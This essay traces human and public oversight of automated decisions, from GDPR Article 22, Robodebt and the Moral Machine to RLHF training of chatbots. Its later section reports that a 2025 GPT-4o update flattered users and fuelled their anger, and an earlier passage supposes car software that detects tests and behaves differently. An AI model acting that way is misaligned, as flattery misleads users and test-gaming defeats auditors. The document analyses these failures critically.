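Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people, with several exceptions, the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend, so Article 22 still covers such a score when a bank employee signs the refusal.

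Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to stay aware of. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules.

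### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define the term precisely.

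Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges tend to trust software too little. They frequently overrule its recommendations to release defendants before trial, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the software's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

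Green's more serious charge is that promising human review makes bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The program estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again within two years. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors, and it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and that if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. He thinks a government that expects officials to keep correcting a program should improve the program or stop using it.

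He proposes that an agency justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it, provide evidence that the oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using either. Rahwan also looked beyond individual reviewers, because no single person can settle a conflict between different groups' values.

### When review helps

Green's evidence doesn't show that reviewers are always useless, and he calls it an open empirical question how much better they could become. Whether they reduce errors depends partly on the software. Suppose it gets a share $p$ of decisions wrong, and reviewers correct a share $d$ of those but spoil a share $f$ of the decisions that were right. Review reduces the number of errors only if

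$$p\,d > (1-p)\,f.$$

If reviewers at the benefits office correct 60% of the wrong decisions and spoil 4% of the right ones, they reduce errors only when the software gets more than 6.25% of claims wrong. With software that gets 2,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, they correct 1,200 and spoil 320, so errors fall to 1,120. With better software that gets 500 wrong, they correct 300 and spoil 380, so errors rise to 580. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments. Adding AI tended to help where people alone had done better than the AI, but where the AI had done better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

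The office could get more from its reviewers by giving them only disputed decisions. Suppose 200 of the 500 people with wrong decisions complain, and so do 190 of the 9,500 people with right ones. The reviewers then correct 120 wrong decisions and change about 8 right ones to wrong, which reduces the errors from 500 to 388. But the 300 people with wrong decisions who didn't complain get no review. Green objects to relying on complaints because many people don't know they can ask for a review or lack the means to do it.

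Reviewers also do better when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate. Green cites an evaluation in which they overrode many of the tool's errors. They also had the allegations and the family's records, which could give them grounds to doubt a score. In experiments, it has also helped to ask reviewers for a provisional decision before they see the software's answer. These measures take staff time, which agencies often buy the software to save.

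### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services began the scheme that became known as Robodebt when the government was looking for savings. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The department compared the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with the annual earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.

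The rates in this example are invented. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit she received | Benefit due on the average |
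|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | Not relevant |
| 14 to 26 | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |

The system calculates that the department has overpaid her by $450 thirteen times, and she gets a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing. The method is reliable for people with steady earnings, but many people claim income support because their earnings are irregular.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) compared the scheme with earlier practice, in a passage included in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, contacted the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate. They reviewed about 20,000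 discrepancies from each year. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little human involvement from the department as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the figures, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier.

The department had warnings. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, was uneasy in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing. A later pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Yet the proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

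### Where the complaints and rulings went

Those running the scheme judged it by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a false debt counted towards both. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. In January 2017 a longtime worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, spoke to a journalist about incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's allegations, staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Alan Tudge, the responsible minister, dictated comments for the journalist in less than 15 minutes, and none of them addressed incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the claims, although the department had recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check.

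Recipients could also appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down averaging in many cases. The department went on using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials identify significant rulings and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Without those steps, the people in charge of a rule might never learn that a tribunal had corrected a decision based on it.

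The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the scheme as a whole and began doing so in early 2017. According to the extracts that Self Employed Australia reproduces, two government departments deceived the Ombudsman's office and tried to avoid handing over legal advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials replied that averaging used the best available evidence. The commission knew of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. It found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but never to a substantive review of the wider problem.

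In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates heavy criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016, almost three years before the announcement. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt that involved averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

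An officer who had to average the tax office's figures would have produced the same false debts as Robodebt, only more slowly. The old reviews were better because officers could ask employers when people had worked and act on the answer. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is too simple, because the scheme's first version was manual, and human staff, tribunal members and investigators all dealt with it later.

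The commission also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Such a body could look for faults across thousands of cases, which no reviewer of single claims can do. It would still need honest answers from the agencies, so the commission wanted officials to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

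### Who takes the blame

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sink" for a rule or procedure that determines a decision so that nobody seems responsible for it. For example, an airline agent who refuses a refund because of company policy did not write the policy and can't change it, and the passenger has no way to reach anyone who can. Davies draws on Beer's account of organisations, in which a complaint is information that has to reach someone able to act on it. An accountability sink prevents this, and also protects managers from blame.

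Much of Robodebt fits this description. Recipients dealt with a website, staff could not check its results, and tribunal rulings did not change the rule. But an accountability sink can work without anyone being dishonest, whereas Robodebt lasted partly because officials hid information from an investigator. Responsibility had not disappeared, either. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), whose investigators questioned them and heard from more than 40 witnesses in all. Two official inquiries needed thousands of documents to trace decisions that a recipient could not have traced from a debt notice.

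In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another way of misplacing blame, the moral crumple zone. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who chose it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

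The department had removed most of Robodebt's operators, which left few to blame, and officials blamed the recipients instead. Internal legal advisers seem to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, and the department routinely added a 10% penalty. Elish was writing about people such as pilots, who have at least some control over the machine, whereas Robodebt's recipients could only go online and try to prove the department wrong.

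## Society in the loop, 2016 to 2024

In an essay first published online in August 2016, Rahwan argued that a single overseer is enough for software only when everyone shares its goal. A pilot watching an autopilot can assume the passengers want to land safely. But an expert who oversees millions of self-driving cars, or the software that chooses what news millions of voters see, has to take sides between people who disagree about the goal. Robodebt was different, because everyone who dealt with it could at least agree that people who owe nothing should not get a bill.

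Rahwan thought society needed to agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and on how to share the benefits and burdens, before anyone could oversee such software properly. For example, if driverless cars make roads safer, someone has to decide how much of the added safety goes to passengers and how much to pedestrians.

Rahwan put the proposal as a formula, "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society in the loop and HITL for human in the loop. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement that makes a government's power legitimate because the people it governs consent to that power and can hold the government to account. Rahwan wanted a similar agreement among the people an algorithm affects. He expected society's loop to run more slowly than a pilot's, at about the pace of public comment on new laws. The formula includes a social contract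 but doesn't provide a way to establish one. Citizens can use elections and courts to hold a government to its obligations, but nobody had built an equivalent for a news filter.

### Three gaps

Rahwan described three gaps between the idea and its practice. The first is between the lawyers and ethicists who are good at spotting violations of people's rights and the engineers who write the code. An engineer cannot simply program a bank's computer to be fair. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants from one district would repay, and 50 of 100 from another. A bank that lends to exactly those people treats everyone who would repay alike, but approves 80% of applicants from one district and 50% from the other. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. Either policy could count as fair, so someone has to tell the engineer which one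 to use.

The second gap concerns side effects and trade-offs. A carmaker has a reason to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, because passengers pay for the car. The extra risk to pedestrians may come from many small design choices, which makes it hard to measure. Even with exact figures, people would still have to negotiate the trade-off. Rahwan compared this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road accidents, but regulators look for a higher limit that the public will accept. People's answers also depend on whether they expect to be passengers. In 2016 Rahwan and two colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers.

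The third gap is checking that the software keeps to the agreement. Reading the code reveals little, since discrimination often comes from the data. Rahwan suggested that auditors test the software's behaviour instead, for example by sending invented job applications to a hiring program. A company could cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. A self-driving car's software might detect a simulated test because the test contains unusually many moral dilemmas. Auditors would therefore have to keep monitoring cars on real roads.

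In the best-known attempts to close the first gap, researchers asked people what the software should do. The journalist Walter Lippmann had argued in the 1920s that the public cannot know enough to settle questions of policy. Rahwan accepted much of this, but replied that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values. For example, a doctor can tell people what exercise does for their health, but not how much they should care about living longer.

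### Forty million decisions about runaway cars

Rahwan and his colleagues had already built the largest of these surveys, a website called the Moral Machine. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. In one dilemma, it must either hit pedestrians, including a doctor and a cat, who are crossing on a green light, or hit a barrier and kill its passengers, including an elderly man and a girl. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The program draws the victims from 20 kinds of character and varies whether they are passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

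*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, at least 100 responses came from each of 130 of these, and most people chose to spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers. People also tended to favour larger groups and the young. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries.

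The researchers hoped their results would contribute to principles for machine ethics that people everywhere could accept. Germany had already taken a different approach in 2017, when an ethics commission set up by its transport ministry said that a car must not choose between victims based on personal features such as age. One purpose of such a rule is to protect people whom others value less, so a popular preference for saving the young does not prove the commission wrong.

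The survey also did not let people say that the car should ignore who the victims were. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in 2020, most people wanted the car to disregard characteristics such as gender and social status. The original answers therefore show how people choose when they have to discriminate, but they don't show whether people want a car to discriminate.

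Participants selected themselves, and many were educated men in their twenties and thirties. Statisticians can give more weight to the answers of older people and women, but they can't correct for whatever led people to play a game about car crashes.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that anyone who uses the survey to judge a car's decisions treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Even a perfect sample would not answer this objection. If 60% of people would save an executive rather than a homeless man, a carmaker learns what most people would do but not whether they are right.

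### A car that consults 1.3 million voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad, Rahwan and colleagues used the survey to make decisions. They argued that a computer could decide ethical dilemmas without agreed moral principles by combining people's opinions. The car would do this only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

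The team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. For each person, the computer estimates a list of weights $\beta$, one for each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of children. If $x$ and $z$ list the features of two outcomes, the probability that the person chooses $x$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between the outcomes' weighted scores. The function $\Phi$, from the normal distribution, turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one close to 100%.

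Running more than a million models would take too long in an emergency, so the team averages everyone's weights in advance. In an accident, the car uses the average weights to score each option and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose a car can save either two jaywalkers or one person crossing legally, and only two features matter. The scores below use invented weights for two voters.

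| | Weight per life | Weight for crossing legally | Score for two jaywalkers | Score for one legal pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Second voter | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The first voter would save the legal pedestrian with a probability of 62%, and the second would save the two jaywalkers with a probability of 79%. The average favours the jaywalkers because the second voter's preference is stronger, but only in the sense that this voter answers more consistently.

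On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging loses little, but the test does not compare the models with the people they represent. About 14 answers per voter are very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation using invented voters with only ten weights each, Noothigattu and colleagues found the right winner 84.3% of the time from 30 answers per voter and 92.4% from 100. They acknowledged that 14 might be too few, and cited later work that improved the predictions by assuming that the voters' weights come from a common distribution.

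*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises a different worry in its title. To see how it applies to averaging, suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people the car saves, and 30% care only about how young they are. Put the difference in numbers and the difference in age on scales from 0 to 1, and suppose that both are spread evenly over those scales. The average weights are 0.7 for numbers and 0.3 for youth. When the larger group is also the older one, the car saves the younger group only if

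$$0.3 \times \text{age difference} > 0.7 \times \text{difference in numbers},$$

which happens in 3/14 of such cases, or 21%. The minority gets its way less often than its share of the voters, though more often than under simple majority voting, where it would always lose.

The majority could even keep the minority from ever winning by answering as though youth counted slightly against a victim. If its members gave youth a weight of about −0.43, the average weight on youth would fall to zero. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to do this because they were playing a game, but they would have a reason if real cars used their answers.

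The designers also make choices that no voter can change. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that omitting race and ethnicity from the survey was itself an ethical choice. Most people would probably approve of it, but it shows that the team relied on a moral principle before it counted any votes. The paper also notes that Noothigattu and colleagues called the system's decisions "credible", which is not the same as ethical.

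### Who gets a kidney

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients each have type B and a donor of type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first, and a matching program may choose between them arbitrarily.

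Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to break such ties. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. First, 100 people each named four patient characteristics that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and ten times as something to ignore, although the researchers had mentioned age as an example. The researchers kept age and two other popular categories, health-related behaviour and general health.

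They gave each category two values, which made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then compared every possible pair, 28 in all, and said who should get a kidney. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient $i$ a score $p_i$ so that

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
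| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

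By this formula, the first patient would be preferred to the second about 81% of the time. As Noothigattu and colleagues pointed out, such a preference does not make saving the first patient four times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues limited the effect of this problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the way of reaching that number with the highest total score.

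The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. Both the ordinary program and the new one matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the new one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were hard to match anyway, such as those with a patient of blood type O. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order barely changed the results, so only the order of the scores mattered.

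Freedman and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and advised against using its weights for real patients. The participants might not represent the public, and they had no expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They may have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they expected a transplant to help such patients less, or because they blamed the patients for being ill. A hospital might accept the first reason and reject the second, but it couldn't tell from the scores which one participants had.

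People's answers may also change from one day to the next. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. They reported in 2024 that people changed their answers in controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

If people's answers change at random, the totals are not affected much. For example, if 60% of people favour one patient and a random 15% of answers are reversed, the survey will record 57% support and the same patient will still win. Random changes do more harm when each person's answers are used to train a model of that person. If people change their answers because they have no settled view, the model may have nothing definite to learn.

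### A food charity and a few dozen voters

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food, and volunteers take it to organisations such as food pantries. Someone has to decide which of hundreds of organisations gets each donation, and the nearest may not be the one that needs it most. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with the charity on an algorithm for these decisions.

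The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome: the charity's employees, volunteers, and representatives of organisations that gave or received food. Each voter answered questions about pairs of possible recipients and built a model of their own views, which then voted on their behalf. Many answered as many as 100 questions. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this project, report that the models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This is a better test than the one for the car because it compares the models with people's actual choices. Participants also felt confident that their models represented their beliefs.

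The participants knew the work and would have to live with the result, unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine. But there were only a few dozen of them, and someone had to choose them. The families who eat the food were represented only by the organisations that serve them, and a pantry manager may not want what the families want.

A Borda count is one way to combine the models' rankings. With five options, the first choice in each ranking gets four points, the second three, and so on down to zero. Suppose half the rankings put five possible recipients in the order shelter, school, nursery, pantry, soup kitchen. The other half put them in the order pantry, soup kitchen, shelter, school, nursery. The shelter wins with an average of 3 points, ahead of the pantry with 2.5.

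| Recipient | Points from first half | Points from second half | Total | Total without the school and nursery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Pantry | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| School | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Soup kitchen | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nursery | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |

The shelter wins when all five places are open. If the school and the nursery close for the holidays, the pantry wins, even though the voters rank the remaining three in the same order as before. Noothigattu and colleagues use the same pattern of votes to show how a Borda count can produce inconsistent choices.

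### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid all such problems. His theorem covers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings, of three or more options, into one consistent group ranking. Arrow also required that the group ranking agree whenever everybody prefers one option to another, and that the group's order of any two options depend only on how individuals order those two. Any rule that meets all these requirements makes one person a dictator, whose preferences become the group's whatever anyone else wants.

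The Borda count breaks the second condition, since whether the shelter ranks above the pantry depends on where people rank the school. Majority votes on each pair avoid that problem but can fail to give a consistent ranking. For example, if three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting meets all the conditions, or to questions on which people's preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, if voters are choosing how many miles a volunteer should drive, and each prefers numbers closer to their own ideal, the median ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote.

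Arrow also assumed that voters supply only rankings. The system for cars uses the strength of people's preferences as well. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that removing losing options never changes the winner in their averaged model, because it replaces the voters with one average voter whose scores do not depend on which options are available. But averaging requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and the minority in the earlier example might not accept the comparison.

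Arrow's theorem doesn't show that collective decisions are arbitrary or that all voting rules are equally bad. Nor does it establish how often a rule will produce an odd result. A charity can reasonably choose the Borda count and accept an occasional one. Someone still has to choose the rule, and the same votes may send the food somewhere else under a different rule.

### Participation as unpaid work

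In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that companies could use participation to make machine learning look more democratic without giving anyone more power. They pointed out that much participation is work. People who identify traffic lights in a picture to prove they are human, for example, may be labelling data for an image-recognition system without knowing it or being paid. Sloane and colleagues also distinguished consultation, which is often brief and on the designer's terms, from lasting relationships in which participants can pursue their own aims. They called consultation extractive when designers take people's knowledge without giving them a share in the benefits or the decisions.

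Participants in the kidney survey were paid a dollar each for a task that took seven minutes on average. That was reasonable for a proof of concept, but a hospital that adopted their answers could hardly claim that the public was in control. On Arnstein's ladder, the Moral Machine would rank no higher than consultation, because its visitors had no assurance that any carmaker would consider their answers. The food charity's voters would rank higher, because their models were part of the rule for allocating food.

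*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) concludes that participatory projects differ widely and have no shared set of principles. Calling a project participatory therefore indicates little about the power it gives people. The Moral Machine's players, for example, answered questions they had not chosen, and they could not change or stop any system that used their answers.

### Continuing dissent

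*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains why better surveys may not be enough. It distinguishes uncertainty about a norm from indeterminacy. If people already agree how much extra driving is worthwhile to reach a poorer neighbourhood, the charity is uncertain only until it asks them. If they have never settled the matter, the norm is indeterminate and there is no answer to find, although a survey will still produce a number because the form requires one.

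Boerstler's results fit two explanations of why people change their answers. They may have a definite view and apply it carelessly, or they may have no view yet. Collecting more answers would help if they are careless. If they have no view yet, they need to discuss the question and perhaps try out an answer, and their views may change once they see the consequences.

Some decisions stay difficult even after discussion. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who used it for a choice between options that are similarly important, but in such different ways that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. An example might be choosing between fresh vegetables for a nursery and a hot meal for homeless people. A developer who scores both options on one scale has already made the choice, perhaps without noticing.

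Their alternative is continuing feedback, including dissent, which they define as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the existing consensus. For example, a pantry might complain that it has to throw away milk because the algorithm does not account for which organisations have a fridge. No answer to the original questions could have revealed this, even if the models predicted every choice perfectly. The charity would have to add a feature, changing what the system measures. Another pantry might object to the very aim of saving volunteers' time, which would require changing the goal.

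Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able to dissent at every stage: when developers decide a system's purpose, choose its features, tune it and put it into use. If people still object and reach no consensus about the features, the developers should keep open the option of not building the system. Once the system is running, people need both exit and voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. A food pantry has exit if it can leave the scheme without losing its supply of food, and voice if it can propose changes and the charity regularly considers and tests them. Voice matters more for people who depend on state benefits, because they have no other benefits office to go to.

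This is a strong criticism of a single survey, but the researchers who ran the surveys could accept much of it. Rahwan expected values and technology to keep changing each other and wanted continuous monitoring. Noothigattu and colleagues hoped to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time. Either could repeat a survey every year to track changes of opinion, but it would still miss the fridge unless someone outside the design team could change the questions.

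Dobbe and colleagues offer a framework that they do not test in an experiment, and it leaves open when dissent should prevail. If 30 of a charity's 40 voters accept the algorithm and ten keep objecting, further discussion may help, but the food will spoil in the meantime. A veto for the ten would not be neutral, because it would preserve the old way of allocating food, which may have been worse for others. The charity would probably still need a vote and a way for the losers to reopen the question when they have new evidence.

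The framework also depends on who has the power to act on an objection. Dobbe and colleagues note that a few technology companies control much of AI development, and that critics say organisations increasingly co-opt participatory methods. They want democratic oversight with "the teeth" to respond to new hazards, a power that the tribunal hearing Robodebt appeals lacked.

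## Public input into the behaviour of language models, 2022 to 2026

No carmaker was waiting for the answers people gave to the Moral Machine, but companies that build chatbots need people's answers to train their software. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word. That makes it good at continuing a passage but unreliable at doing what someone asks. Since 2022, developers have commonly addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to write the kind they prefer.

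### Training on people's choices

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in 2022, in a paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The model wrote several answers to the same request, and a paid rater ranked them. A second program, called the reward model, learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score $r$. It used the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney study, with the scores on a logarithmic scale:

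$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, for example, the reward model should score A about 0.85 points higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from straying too far from its starting point, because otherwise it may find strange text that the reward model overrates. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

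$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose A and B were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds in favour of A become $e^{0.85/0.2}$, or about 70 to 1. The model gives A about 99% of the time, although 30% of the raters preferred B.

People are the sensors in this feedback loop, but a reward model stands in for them during most of the training and may score far more answers than the raters ever read. If the reward model has learned that raters like long answers, the language model will write long answers whether or not they are better, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The developers can correct this by collecting new comparisons, which adds a slower loop around the fast one.

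OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The same raters could therefore have produced a different model under different instructions.

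The raters have changed since then, but their role is much the same. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that the comparisons typically come from paid annotators and that training resolves their disagreements only implicitly. The arithmetic of training overrides a 30% minority of raters without anyone deciding that it should.

### When users' approval became part of the target

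Ordinary users also rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

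An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can have a large effect. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan, and it can reply candidly or with flattery. The main signal scores the candid reply 1.2 points higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply leads by

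$$2w - 1.2(1 - w) = 3.2w - 1.2.$$

The table uses the earlier formula with $\beta$ at 0.2, and assumes that both replies were equally likely before training.

| Weight on thumbs | Lead of the flattering reply | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.20 | under 1% |
| 20% | −0.56 | 6% |
| 30% | −0.24 | 23% |
| 40% | 0.08 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 88% |

Between weights of 30% and 40%, the model goes from flattering people occasionally to flattering them most of the time. A developer who had tested only the lower weights might not expect this.

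OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. It gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These users liked it, which is unsurprising, since OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and released the update.

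OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first post about the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A click records how someone feels when they read an answer, but not how they feel six months later, after putting their savings into a business.

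Like Beer's household meters, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't record the reason for a rating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback forms in 32 AI products and found that many were hard to find or unclear. It cites an analysis which concluded that ChatGPT's form encourages quick, frequent ratings of performance and discourages users from discussing problems together. It also cites a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. The average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups. Better forms would give developers more information, but developers would still choose which comments to act on and how much weight to give them.

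OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery in its Model Spec, a public document first issued in 2024 that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In control-loop terms, OpenAI had a goal but no sensor to measure whether the model was meeting it. The episode therefore gives the public reason to ask for both a say in the rules and some assurance that the model follows them. Most attempts at public input have concentrated on the rules.

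### A constitution from a thousand Americans

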